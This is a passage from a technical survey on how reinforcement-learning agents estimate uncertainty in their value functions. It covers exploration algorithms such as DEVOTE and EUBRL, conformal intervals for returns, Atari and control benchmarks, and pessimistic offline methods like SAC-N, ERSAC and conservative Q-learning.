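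1. The base $b(s,a)$ learns the ordinary value from the real rewards, and is the same for all members.
2. The corrector $c(s,a,z)$ learns to equal $-g(s,a,z)$ on the state-action pairs in the data.
3. The part $h(s,a,z)$ learns the discounted leftovers of later states, with the target $\gamma(g+c+h)(s',a',z)$.

The new loss is the sum of the three squared errors. The ordinary loss squares the sum of the same errors, so it also contains products of different errors, which let one part compensate for another. The ordinary loss is at most three times the new loss. With fixed targets and sufficiently flexible networks, minimising the new loss also minimises the ordinary one.

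At the fixed point, the part of $Q$ that differs between members is

$$(g+c+h)(s,a,z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,(g+c)(s_t,a_t,z)\Big].$$

The leftover $g + c$ thus acts as a reward that is close to zero where the agent has data and usually larger elsewhere. Each member keeps its own prior function, so its leftover is the same whenever the agent returns to a state. On a loop with $\gamma = 0.9$, a leftover of 0.3 adds up to 3, which is correct for a persistent error, whereas the recursions with fresh noise understated such errors. But the formula doesn't include real rewards, so it measures missing coverage and not reward noise.

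The test of values used two simulated robots, a pole on a cart and a running "cheetah". The researchers froze a partly trained policy and trained only the value networks for two million steps, with three seeds and five length scales. For each robot, they took six body positions and varied one speed over 20 values, giving 120 states. Each reference value was the average of 16 rollouts of up to 2,500 steps. They classed the third of the states the policy visited most often as familiar and the third it visited least often as unfamiliar.

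On the cart, the separated loss improved both the detection score and the correlation with the value error across the length scales, and gave values closer to the reference. The ordinary loss gave almost the same uncertainty everywhere. On the cheetah, the separated loss improved both measures at length scales of 2.5 and above, but not consistently below that. The ordinary loss strongly overestimated the cheetah's values when the length scale was small.

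These are improvements in ranking. Both methods predicted poorly in some rarely visited states, and the reference value sometimes lay outside the one-standard-deviation band. The paper states that these bands are not calibrated intervals. For exploration, its final algorithm moves further from calibration by summing the absolute values of the leftovers. Positive and negative leftovers then no longer cancel, so the total is a bonus, not an estimate of the standard deviation.

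### One network instead of an ensemble

Training many networks takes a lot of compute, so several methods try to get the same information from a single network. Random network distillation, a popular exploration method, trains a network to imitate a fixed random network and treats the remaining error as a sign of novelty. This error concerns only the current state, and *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede et al., 2025) extends the idea to values.

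They treat the fixed random network $g$ as if it were a Q-function and compute the reward for which it would be correct:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma g(s',a').$$

A second network $u$ learns the value of this artificial reward from the recorded transitions by temporal-difference learning, with next actions drawn from the policy being evaluated. The uncertainty is half the squared difference between $u$ and $g$. If the data cover everything the policy would do, $u$ can recover $g$, which makes the uncertainty zero.

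Suppose the data contain only action a, but the policy takes action b in the third state of a chain. With no data on b, $u$ stays at its initial value there, say 1 away from $g$. With $\gamma = 0.7$, $u$ is then wrong by 0.7 in the second state and by 0.49 in the first, even though the agent has data on the action it takes in both. The method therefore propagates uncertainty from missing data in later states back to earlier ones, without a second value function for uncertainty.

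For infinitely wide networks, the paper proves that the expected uncertainty equals the variance of an ensemble of Q-networks that differ only in their initial weights. In practice, one network has several outputs, each with its own random target. The uncertainty averaged over $M$ outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of $M+1$ separate networks. The proof assumes a simplified form of training in which the networks do not learn new features.

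Zanger and colleagues tested the method on fixed data from a grid world where an agent must open a door of a given colour. The policy that had collected the data was expert at most tasks but always failed at some, such as opening doors in the north wall. Before each episode, the new agent could reject the colours with the highest uncertainty, and then had to attempt one of the others. The average returns were:

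| Method | Grid size 5 | Grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Single network | 10.54 | 6.72 |

The single network matched the ensemble of 35, with overlapping 90% confidence intervals at both sizes. Plain random network distillation did worse than random rejection, but it improved greatly, to 10.41 and 5.64, when it carried uncertainty back from later states and used a prior for that uncertainty.

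Rejecting the most uncertain colours requires only a correct ranking, so this experiment can't show whether the uncertainty estimates have the right scale. The theorem can't show this either, because it compares the method with an ensemble rather than with the true error. The ensemble's variance depends on the network's structure, its initial weights and the transitions in the data, but not on the real rewards. If the ensemble's intervals are ten times too narrow, the single network's intervals will be too.

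### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from observed errors. In its basic form, one trains any model, computes its absolute errors on 99 held-out cases and takes the 90th smallest as the half-width of the interval for a new case. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. The interval therefore contains the outcome with at least 90% probability, however poor the model is.

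The method needs observed outcomes, and an agent can observe returns but not Q-values, so the guarantee applies to single returns. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines its target as the random discounted return from one starting state. Action B gives a return of 0 or 2 with equal chance, so a 90% interval for its return must contain both numbers, even though 1,000 trials are enough to estimate its mean to within about 0.03.

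An interval for single returns does not always contain the expected value. If an action pays 0 in 95% of cases and 100 in the rest, an interval containing only 0 covers 95% of returns, but the Q-value is 5. Returns always equal the Q-value only when neither the environment nor the policy involves chance.

Intervals for expected values do exist in off-policy evaluation, which evaluates a policy using data that another policy collected. One approach reweights the recorded returns to represent the new policy, then derives a lower bound on its average value from a concentration inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) and *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) both object that such methods cover only a policy's average effect and ignore how much individual outcomes vary. The objection is sensible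 when a doctor wants to know what may happen to one patient, but the average effect is the right target for assessing how well founded an agent's Q-value is.

Conformal intervals are difficult to construct over long horizons, even for returns, because recorded trajectories end before the discounted total is complete and successive states are not independent. Earlier methods weighted each trajectory by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, multiplied over all steps. If this ratio is 1.2 at each step, the weight is 2.5 after 5 steps but 237 after 30, so a few trajectories can dominate the result.

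Gan and colleagues use only $k$ recorded steps. They add up $k$ observed rewards, draw the rest of the return from a learned return distribution, and compare this total with the predicted value. They sample the held-out segments at random to weaken the dependence between neighbouring steps, with weights that correct for the difference between the policies. As the number of held-out segments grows, the probability of covering a new return is at least

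$$1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,\overline{|\hat w-w|}-\sqrt{2L\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[\bar W_1]}.$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is the intended coverage and $\overline{|\hat w-w|}$ is the average absolute error in the weights. $L$ is an upper bound on the density of returns, and $\bar W_1$ is the largest Wasserstein error of the learned return distribution over all states.

The guarantee can be much weaker than the intended 90%. With perfect weights, $\gamma = 0.8$, $L = 0.2$ and an expected Wasserstein error of 0.1, the guarantee is 72% for $k = 1$ and 79% for $k = 5$. A larger $k$ reduces the influence of the learned distribution but makes the weights harder to estimate.

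Actual coverage was better than this. The researchers tested a two-state problem with 400 recorded trajectories and a continuous-state problem with 200, all 30 steps long, and repeated each experiment 50 times. Coverage stayed close to 90% for every $k$ from 1 to 5, with and without a change of policy, though the intervals became wider as $k$ increased. Intervals taken straight from the learned quantiles covered too few returns.

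The guarantee holds on average over starting states, so intervals can be too narrow for some states if they are too wide for others. When the policy changes, the guarantee also requires the old policy to have given every action in every state a probability above some fixed minimum. The theorem therefore does not cover actions that the old policy never took, for which epistemic uncertainty is greatest.

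## Whether value uncertainty improves exploration

An agent can explore well with inaccurate uncertainty intervals, as long as its estimates lead it to places where it can learn something useful. In most published tests, agents that use value uncertainty explore better than agents that explore by sometimes acting at random. The evidence that more accurate uncertainty estimates improve exploration is much weaker.

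### How a spread changes what an agent does

An optimistic agent ranks actions by their estimated value plus a multiple of its standard deviation, while an agent that uses Thompson sampling ranks them by randomly drawn values. In the version of O'Donoghue and colleagues, it computes

$$\bar Q(s,a) + \beta\,\zeta_a\sqrt{u(s,a)},$$

where $u$ is the computed variance, $\zeta_a$ is a fresh standard normal number and $\beta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has an estimated value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the optimistic agent adds one standard deviation, it always takes the first action. With $\beta = 1$, Thompson sampling picks the second about 16% of the time.

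Under either rule, an agent seeks out a distant state only if uncertainty about that state raises the uncertainty of the actions that lead there. This matters in Deep Sea, an $N \times N$ grid where the agent starts in the top left corner and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Each move right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$. The only positive reward, 1, is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. With $N = 50$, an agent that chooses at random succeeds less than once in 100 trillion episodes.

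Suppose an optimistic agent knows everything except the reward in that corner, which it expects to be 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If its bonus covers only the next reward, going right at the start brings a penalty and no bonus, so the agent goes left. If it instead propagates the uncertainty back to earlier states with a discount factor of 0.99, going right at the start brings a bonus of about 0.6, which far exceeds the total penalty of 0.01 for the trip.

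### DEVOTE

Diaz-Bone and colleagues built an exploration algorithm called DEVOTE on the four-part Q-function from their calibration tests. The leftover $g + c$, the part of a random prior function that training has not cancelled, again serves as the sign of an unfamiliar place. DEVOTE trains two policies. One maximises the value $b$ learned from real rewards. The other collects all the data and maximises

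$$\frac{b(s,a)}{S} + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,|g+c|(s,a,z) + h(s,a,z)\,\big],$$

plus a term that rewards random behaviour. Here $h$ is the discounted sum of the leftovers the agent can expect later, and $z$ indexes the ensemble member. The scaling factor $S$ follows the range of the learned values, so that large rewards don't drown out the bonus.

DEVOTE's bonus overstates the uncertainty because it adds up absolute values, much as summing standard deviations does. If ten leftovers are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.32, but their absolute values add up to 0.8 on average. Even so, Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that absolute values gave a more stable signal and better exploration in both continuous tasks where they tested the change.

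The bonus also changes as the agent explores, because visited places stop being novel. Neural networks can lose the ability to adapt to these changes. DEVOTE therefore partially resets $h$ and the exploring policy every 250,000 steps by moving their weights halfway towards new random values. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, agents with stronger resets visited more of the maze, over five seeds per setting. In one run without resets, the agent stayed in the part it already knew while the other arm was still unexplored.

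The main tests used five seeds per method and two kinds of task. Three tasks had no rewards: a 50 × 50 Deep Sea grid, a spiral maze and the simulated cheetah. In these, the researchers measured coverage, the share of small regions the agent visited at least once. In two robot tasks, they measured reward over 40 million steps. A four-legged robot had to walk around a wall blocking the direct way to its goal, and an arm had to carry a cube to a target after learning to lift it. Both robots could learn the basic skill from a simple reward, but that reward did not lead them to the goal.

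The baselines used the same underlying agent, soft actor-critic (SAC), which on its own explores only by keeping its actions somewhat random. DEVOTE had the best coverage in the maze and on the cheetah, matched the best baseline on Deep Sea, and earned the most reward in both robot tasks. The baselines were much less consistent:

- Random network distillation did better than SAC on Deep Sea and the cheetah but failed in the spiral maze. It was the only baseline to reach the walking robot's goal, yet with the cube it covered less space than SAC.
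- Thompson sampling with an ensemble and random prior functions did well in the maze but helped little on Deep Sea or the cheetah.
- SOMBRL, which gets its bonus from uncertainty in a learned model of the environment, improved on SAC in all three tasks without rewards.

Removing one component at a time showed that different tasks need different components. Training the corrector separately helped in all three reward-free tasks. Resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps moving. The cosine prior functions mattered on the cheetah task but hardly at all on Deep Sea, where each cell has its own input, so almost any random function can distinguish new cells from old ones.

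The comparison somewhat favours DEVOTE. The researchers picked the length scale of its prior functions separately for each task, after a preliminary test of how well the agent explored with each value. The best value was 1 in the maze and 7.5 on the cheetah, and the choice strongly affected coverage in both. The paper describes no similar tuning of the baselines, and the researchers changed SOMBRL to train on real transitions instead of simulated ones. Diaz-Bone and colleagues offer no guarantee of efficient exploration.

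### EUBRL and its regret guarantee

Ma and Lee prove such a guarantee for EUBRL, an algorithm for problems small enough for tables. The agent plans in the average environment, the mean MDP. This ignores the value of information, so EUBRL replaces the estimated reward $\bar r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = (1-p)\,\bar r(s,a) + p\,E(s,a), \qquad p = \frac{E(s,a)}{E_{\max}},$$

where $E$ measures uncertainty about the reward and the next state, and $E_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. Suppose $E_{\max} = 4$ and the estimated reward is 1. For an untried action, $E = 4$ and the new reward is 4, so the estimate has no influence. As $E$ falls to 2 and then 0.4, the new reward falls to 1.5 and 0.94. An ordinary bonus would simply add $E$ to the estimate and give 5, 3 and 1.4. The purpose of the weighting is to keep an unreliable reward estimate from influencing the plan.

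The guarantee concerns regret, which adds up, over all steps, how much less the agent's current policy is worth than the best policy. With high probability, the regret after $T$ steps in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions is at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero. The first term matches a limit that no algorithm can beat, and it dominates once $T$ exceeds $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$. With five states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, that takes 2,500 steps. With the 2,500 states of a 50 × 50 grid and $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes about three trillion, so for problems of that size the bound says little about a realistic amount of training.

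The guarantee also depends on the prior. It holds if the agent uses a Dirichlet prior for transitions and a normal prior for mean rewards with a known noise level. It can fail if the agent must also learn the noise level, because rewards that happen not to vary can make the computed uncertainty vanish too early. Ma and Lee nevertheless used a prior that treats the noise level as unknown in their experiments, since it adapted better to noisy environments. They also constructed a choice between two actions in which, with high probability, a confidently wrong prior makes the agent take the worse action indefinitely.

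Two of the tests are old benchmarks. Chain has five states and unreliable actions, and Loop has two deterministic loops that pay different amounts. These are the average total rewards over 1,000 steps and 500 seeds:

| Agent | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| Bonus from posterior variance | 3,465 | not reported |
| Bonus from visit counts and the prior | 3,430 | 386 |
| Unknown actions assumed to pay the maximum | 3,090 | 394 |
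| Thompson sampling over environments | 3,158 | 377 |
| Mean MDP without a bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

The last row shows that some bonus clearly helps. The lead over the best competing methods is tiny, and on Chain it is smaller than the standard error of 16.

The methods differed more clearly on the harder tests, which were run over 20 seeds. Most agents solved the ordinary Deep Sea grid, but in a version with random rewards and transitions, only EUBRL with a more exploratory prior never failed. In LazyChain, a new task, the agent starts in the middle of a chain and receives a reward of −1 for each ordinary move. If each end is ten moves away, going right gives a total reward of 10, while going left or doing nothing gives 0. EUBRL solved this task more reliably and in fewer steps than the other methods, even with very noisy transitions.

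Thompson sampling over environments did surprisingly badly on large Deep Sea grids. Luis and colleagues also found this in runs of 1,000 episodes with five seeds, where every optimistic agent learned faster than Thompson sampling. Their exact variance equation gave the lowest regret at every grid size, including lower regret than the looser bound of Zhou and colleagues. This is the best evidence that a more accurate variance improves exploration, since the optimistic agents differed only in how they computed the variance.

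### Earlier results on Atari games

Bootstrapped DQN used disagreement between deep networks to explore Atari games in 2016. Two years later, O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced DQN's occasional random actions with Thompson sampling based on the uncertainty Bellman equation. The change improved the score on 51 of 57 Atari games, with three seeds per game and 200 million frames of training, and slowed training by only about 10%.

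Median scores also depended on how far back each update carried the uncertainty. One version carried it back one step per update and another carried it 150 steps, while both used one-step updates for the ordinary Q-values. The median score was 79% of the human level for DQN, 95% for the one-step version and 126% for the 150-step version. An agent that instead added the local standard deviation to each reward reached a median of only 77%. DQN had a higher mean score than the 150-step version, at 689% against 440%, but a single game, Atlantis, strongly affects the means.

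Janz and colleagues then tested Successor Uncertainties, which keeps the correlations between Q-values, on 49 of the games. It beat the uncertainty Bellman equation on 43 of them, Bootstrapped DQN on 36 and DQN on 42:

| Agent | Median score (human level = 100%) | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Successor Uncertainties | 209% | 38 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 160% | 33 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | 107% | 25 |
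| DQN | 100% | 24 |

The new agent's scores are averages over three seeds, and the other agents' scores come from earlier publications, so the agents differed in more than their uncertainty estimates. For example, O'Donoghue and colleagues note that Bootstrapped DQN used an improved form of Q-learning that raises scores for reasons unrelated to exploration. The version of Bootstrapped DQN in the comparison also had no prior functions.

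A high overall score doesn't guarantee good exploration either, because many Atari games give frequent rewards and an agent can gain a lot on them without deep exploration. Montezuma's Revenge is notoriously hard because the agent must complete a long sequence of moves before it sees any reward. Successor Uncertainties and DQN both scored 0 there, while the uncertainty Bellman equation scored about 500, enough to pick up the first key and leave the first room. With a larger $\beta$ and 500 million frames, the 150-step version reached about 3,000. On Freeway, however, the uncertainty Bellman equation scored 0 and DQN about 31.

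### Continuous control

Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson reported in 2021 that their ensemble version of Bayesian Bellman operators solved continuous-control tasks on which leading actor-critic agents failed. The method also failed without its separate slow weights, so the uncertainty estimate alone can't explain its success.

Luis and colleagues tested their model-based agent, Q-Uncertainty Soft Actor-Critic (QU-SAC), on six simulated control tasks with rare rewards. They added a small penalty for every movement, which discourages exploration. After 500 episodes, QU-SAC performed best in four of the six tasks across five seeds. In the pendulum task, agents that maximised only the average value never explored enough to find the reward, and an agent that used the ensemble's variance directly found it in only some runs. The successful version propagated that variance through a Bellman equation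 that counts some of the uncertainty more than once.

Epistemic Quantile-Regression, which learns the whole value distribution, had the best or nearly the best final result in 13 of 16 control tasks, with ten seeds. Its overall score after 250 episodes was about 17% higher than the next-best method's, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The next-best method learned quantiles from single simulated transitions, so their spread reflected both randomness and missing knowledge.

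Exploration does not seem to explain most of this advantage. Luis and colleagues compared agents on selected tasks, with every agent maximising only the mean of the learned distribution, and traced the advantage mainly to the averaged training targets. Adding a standard deviation to the mean made little difference in tasks with frequent rewards, and it helped in some tasks with rare rewards but hurt in others. It helped greatly in Mountain Car, where a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill, but the rival method, with its mixed spread, did about as well there.

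### What a better score shows

More accurate uncertainty estimates do not consistently explore better, so accuracy may not be the main reason for these gains. The exact variance did explore better on Deep Sea, but with neural networks QU-SAC did best with an estimate that double-counts, and DEVOTE with one that adds absolute values. Sequential Monte Carlo ensembles, which van der Vaart designed to follow the posterior more closely, did not always explore better than ordinary ensembles. In van der Vaart's later tests on Deep Sea, an ensemble of most probable weights beat the full posterior.

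The scale of the uncertainty is usually tuned as well. O'Donoghue and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ and used 0.01 for all the Atari games. Thompson sampling would use a $\beta$ of 1 if the computed standard deviations were correct. The agent that improved on DQN in 51 games therefore explored with a hundredth of the uncertainty it had computed.

A simple novelty signal may account for much of the success. Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out that the prediction error in random network distillation is the same kind of residual as in DEVOTE, and that both methods propagate it back from later states. Neither residual depends on the real rewards. In a task without rewards, every true Q-value is 0, so high coverage shows that an agent can reach new states, but not that its uncertainty matches its errors about value.

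Novelty and value uncertainty lead to different choices when rewards are noisy. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 one time in 20 and otherwise nothing, so its Q-value is 5, and a familiar alternative always gives 4. After five tries, the agent has a 77% chance of having received only zeros. In that case, if its exploration bonus depends only on familiarity and has already faded, it will choose the alternative. An agent whose beliefs allowed for rare, large rewards would keep trying the first action. Coverage tests can't reveal this mistake because they contain no rewards.

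## Whether value uncertainty helps agents that learn from fixed data

An exploring agent that overrates an action will eventually try it and lower its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't test its estimates this way because it has only a fixed record of transitions that another policy collected, such as hospital files or logs of human driving. Offline agents that use value uncertainty therefore usually subtract it from their value estimates, so that poorly known actions get lower values.

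### How a thin record misleads an agent

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates the problem with a single choice. The agent averages the recorded rewards of each action and takes the action with the highest average. Suppose one action has a mean reward of 0.5 and appears 1,000 times in the record, while ten others have a mean of 0 and appear once each. Single rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Every average is an unbiased estimate, but the highest of the ten single rewards is about 1.5 on average. The agent takes one of the ten worse actions about 97% of the time.

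Bootstrapping can amplify errors in the values of actions missing from the data. Suppose a state has two actions that both give a reward of 0 and lead back to the same state. The data contains only the first, and the agent's network values the second 1 above it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the first action is $0.9 \times (Q_1 + 1)$, and repeated updates raise $Q_1$ from 0 toward 9. An error of 1 in the gap between the two values therefore leads to an error of 9 in the value of an action with plenty of data. If the network instead valued the second action 20% above the first, any positive starting value of $Q_1$ would grow by 8% per round without limit.

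### Subtracting the uncertainty

A pessimistic backup replaces each next value with its mean minus a multiple $\beta$ of its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}\big(\bar Q(s',a') - \beta\,\sigma(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

Actions A, B and C all have an estimated value of 1, but with $\beta = 2$ they score 1, 0.94 and −1. The agent avoids C, which it has barely tried. It would take C over A only if C's estimate were above 3, so it may miss a better action. If it subtracted the spread of single payments instead, B would also score −1, even though the agent knows B's mean almost exactly.

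In the example with eleven actions, subtracting two standard deviations reduces the chance of a bad choice from 97% to about 7%.

### When the pessimistic operator still contracts

A penalty that the agent computes once, such as from visit counts, only changes the reward from $r$ to $r - \Gamma$. The altered rewards cancel in the difference between the operator's outputs for two Q-tables, just as ordinary rewards do, so the operator is still a contraction with factor $\gamma$. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a discounted version of pessimistic value iteration that subtracts such a penalty as a negative bonus. But the paper's definition of $\Gamma$ requires it to bound the error for the current value estimate. If the agent recomputes the penalty whenever that estimate changes, the altered rewards no longer cancel.

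A standard deviation taken from the current ensemble changes in this way. Suppose two networks both value the next state at 10, so the score is 10. In another ensemble the two values are 9 and 11, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so the score with $\beta = 2$ is 8. Each network's value differs by only 1 between the ensembles, but after discounting by 0.9 the targets differ by 1.8, so the operator has increased the distance. It may still converge in practice, but Banach's theorem doesn't guarantee it.

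Using the lowest value in the ensemble avoids this problem. The minima of two ensembles can't differ by more than the largest difference between their corresponding entries, so the contraction proof for maxima also works for minima when Q-values are stored in a table.

### What pessimism guarantees

Jin and colleagues don't need a contraction, because their problem has a fixed number of steps $H$ and they work backwards from the last one. At each step, their algorithm does the following:

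1. It estimates the expected reward plus next value from the record.
2. It subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$.
3. It clips the result to the possible range.
4. It picks the action with the highest result.

With high probability, the penalty must be at least as large as the error of the estimate in step 1, for every state, action and time step. The learned policy then earns at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

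less than the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The expectation follows the optimal policy, so only the uncertainty along that policy's path matters.

To prove this, let $e$ be the exact backup of the next estimated value minus the pessimistic estimate. The estimation error lies between $-\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$, and the agent subtracts another $\Gamma$, so $e$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma$. The agent's loss is the sum of $e$ along the optimal path, minus the sum of $e$ along its own path, plus a term that is never positive because the agent picks the action with the highest pessimistic estimate. Since $e$ is never negative, errors on the agent's own path can't add to the loss. Without the penalty, $e$ can be negative, so these errors can add to the loss, as they did with the ten bad actions.

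In that example, penalties of three standard deviations cover the estimation errors for all eleven actions with a probability of about 97%. When they do, the agent loses at most 0.19, which is twice the good action's penalty of 0.095. Any wrong choice would lose 0.5, so the agent must take the good action.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) proves by induction that the pessimistic values never exceed the true values of the learned policy. If the values at later steps are too low, an exact Bellman backup of them is also too low, and a valid penalty covers the estimation error at the current step. The proof therefore needs a separate error bound for each state and action. Neural networks don't come with such bounds, and the calibration tests gave little reason to treat ensemble disagreement as a substitute.

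For problems that are linear in $d$ known features, Jin and colleagues derive a penalty with the same form as the standard deviation in Bayesian regression on a network's last layer. In the tabular case, the penalty is a constant divided by $\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of visits. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, except by factors that depend on $d$ and $H$.

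These factors can be large. With 20 state-action pairs, ten steps, 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the penalty would exceed the largest possible value until a pair had more than 7,000 visits, even if the theorem's unspecified constant were only 1. In practice, researchers therefore choose the size of the penalty by experiment. The algorithm also sums the penalties along a path, which is like adding standard deviations instead of variances, so it is more cautious than necessary about long chains of small independent errors.

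### The lowest value in an ensemble

SAC-N, from *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021), trains $N$ Q-networks and uses the lowest of their values in every target:

$$r + \gamma\Big(\min_i Q_i(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big).$$

The last term rewards random behaviour, as in ordinary soft actor-critic.

Adding networks increases the pessimism, but inefficiently. If the networks' values were independent draws from a bell curve, the lowest would average 0.6 standard deviations below the mean with two networks, 1.5 with ten and 3.0 with 500. On the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks. EDAC, a second method from the same paper, needed fewer than 50 and scored slightly better overall. It adds a training term that makes the networks respond differently to small changes in the action, so they disagree more about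 actions near the recorded ones.

### Uncertainty sets instead of a minimum

Chenreddy and Delage (2026) point out in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that taking the minimum separately for each action ignores how the values vary together. Suppose the policy picks two actions equally often in the next state. One network values them at 2 and 0, the other at 0 and 2. Both networks' estimates average to 1, but SAC-N uses the minimum of 0 for each action and so values the state at 0.

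Their method, Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic (ERSAC), builds a set of plausible value vectors, each with one value per action, and uses the vector that is worst for the current policy. If the set is a box that allows every combination of the networks' values, the method is equivalent to SAC-N. If it contains only weighted averages of the networks' vectors, the state in the example is worth 1. A third option is an ellipsoid around the mean vector $\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$, for which the worst value is

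$$\pi^\top\mu - \rho\sqrt{\pi^\top\Sigma\,\pi}.$$

This again subtracts a multiple of a spread from a mean, but the spread is now that of the state's value under the policy. In the example, the two errors cancel and the value is 1. Chenreddy and Delage choose $\rho$ so that the ellipsoid covers 90% of the sampled vectors.

They tested the method on records of different sizes, collected by policies with three attitudes to risk. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an optimal or reference policy, and the results are averages over ten seeds:

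| Task | Recorded transitions | SAC-N | ERSAC, ellipsoid | Policy that collected the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 100 | 84 | 90 | 93 |
| CartPole | 1,000 | 76 | 79 | 90 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 69 | 97 | 89 |
| Machine replacement | 10,000 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| CartPole | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| LunarLander | 100,000 | 98 | 104 | 89 |

The ellipsoid helped most when data were scarce, which is where a better treatment of epistemic uncertainty should help. But on the smallest datasets for machine replacement and CartPole, both methods did worse than the policy that collected the data.

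A variant that uses less compute replaces the ensemble with one network that takes a random vector as an extra input and computes the ellipsoid directly. On LunarLander, it scored about as well as the ensemble version and took 0.10 seconds per training epoch, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N.

### Penalties learned from recorded returns

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) estimate uncertainty before value learning begins. Their method, Q-Distribution Guided Q-Learning (QDQ), adds up discounted rewards over windows of the recorded trajectories and trains a generative model to produce such returns for any state and action. The standard deviation $H$ of several generated returns serves as the uncertainty. The agent flags actions with a high $H$ and computes a penalised value

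$$Q_L = \begin{cases} Q/H & \text{if flagged,}\\ \beta Q & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is now a number below 1. Targets use the mixture $\alpha Q + (1-\alpha)Q_L$, with $\alpha$ typically around 0.95. If $\beta = 0.9$ and $H = 5$, a value of 10 becomes 9.6 for a flagged action and 9.95 for any other.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting operator is a contraction with factor $\gamma(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\beta)$ if $1/H$ is below $\beta$ for flagged actions. With the flags fixed, the operator only multiplies each next value by a number below 1 before the usual backup, which can't increase differences. But the flagging threshold depends on the actions the current policy takes, so the flags can change during training. Two almost identical tables could then give 9.6 and 9.95 for the same action. The fixed point is also biased. With these settings, the always-paying machine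 would be worth 9.57 instead of 10 even if the agent knew it perfectly.

Another weakness is that division lowers only positive values, and would raise −10 to −9.6. More importantly, $H$ measures the spread of returns, which includes luck, so it would stay at 1 for action B however often B appeared in the record. The model also has to extrapolate to actions that the record doesn't contain. Zhang and colleagues support this extrapolation with an upper bound on how strongly the action can affect the variance, but that bound doesn't show that unfamiliar actions get a larger variance.

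### Whether ensemble members should share targets

SAC-N, EDAC and ERSAC train all networks towards one pessimistic target. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue against this in *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), warning that shared pessimistic targets can produce optimistic values. They recommend that each network compute its own target and that the agent apply the penalty only when it chooses actions.

In the earlier Bootstrapped DQN example, two networks estimate a state's value as 7 and 13. With separate targets, they estimate the value of the familiar step leading to it as 6.3 and 11.7, and the mean of those estimates minus two standard deviations is 3.6. If the networks instead share a target that subtracts two standard deviations from the state's mean value, that target is also $0.9 \times (10 - 6) = 3.6$, so the approaches agree so far.

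Now suppose each network's weights link the value of the step to the value of an unfamiliar action, so that the two always add up to 10. With separate targets, the networks' estimates for the unfamiliar action are 3.7 and −1.7, and its pessimistic score is −4.4. With the shared target, both estimates are 6.4, so the agent can no longer detect uncertainty from disagreement between them. The penalty on the later state has raised the average estimate for the unfamiliar action from 1 to 6.4.

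Chenreddy and Delage acknowledge a related danger, that the distribution can collapse to a single point if all sampled values are trained towards the same target. The method therefore needs early stopping, a prior or some other safeguard.

QU-SAC, the model-based agent that Luis and colleagues also used for exploration, keeps a separate target for each of its environment models and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation only when it updates the policy. On twelve data sets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, QU-SAC averaged 70.2, compared with 68.7 for RAMBO, which is pessimistic without estimating uncertainty, and 79.3 for CBOP, which infers uncertainty about Q-values from predicted returns. With the highest and lowest quarters of the results left out, RAMBO averaged slightly more than QU-SAC, at 78.0 to 77.1.

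The reported version of QU-SAC also took the lower of two Q-networks' estimates for each model. Without this second form of pessimism, it averaged 70.4, so its variance estimate was enough on its own for these tasks. On the hopper, most of the other uncertainty estimates that Luis and colleagues tried did much better with the minimum.

### Lowering unfamiliar actions without estimating uncertainty

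Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't estimate uncertainty at all. It adds a term to the ordinary training loss:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big].$$

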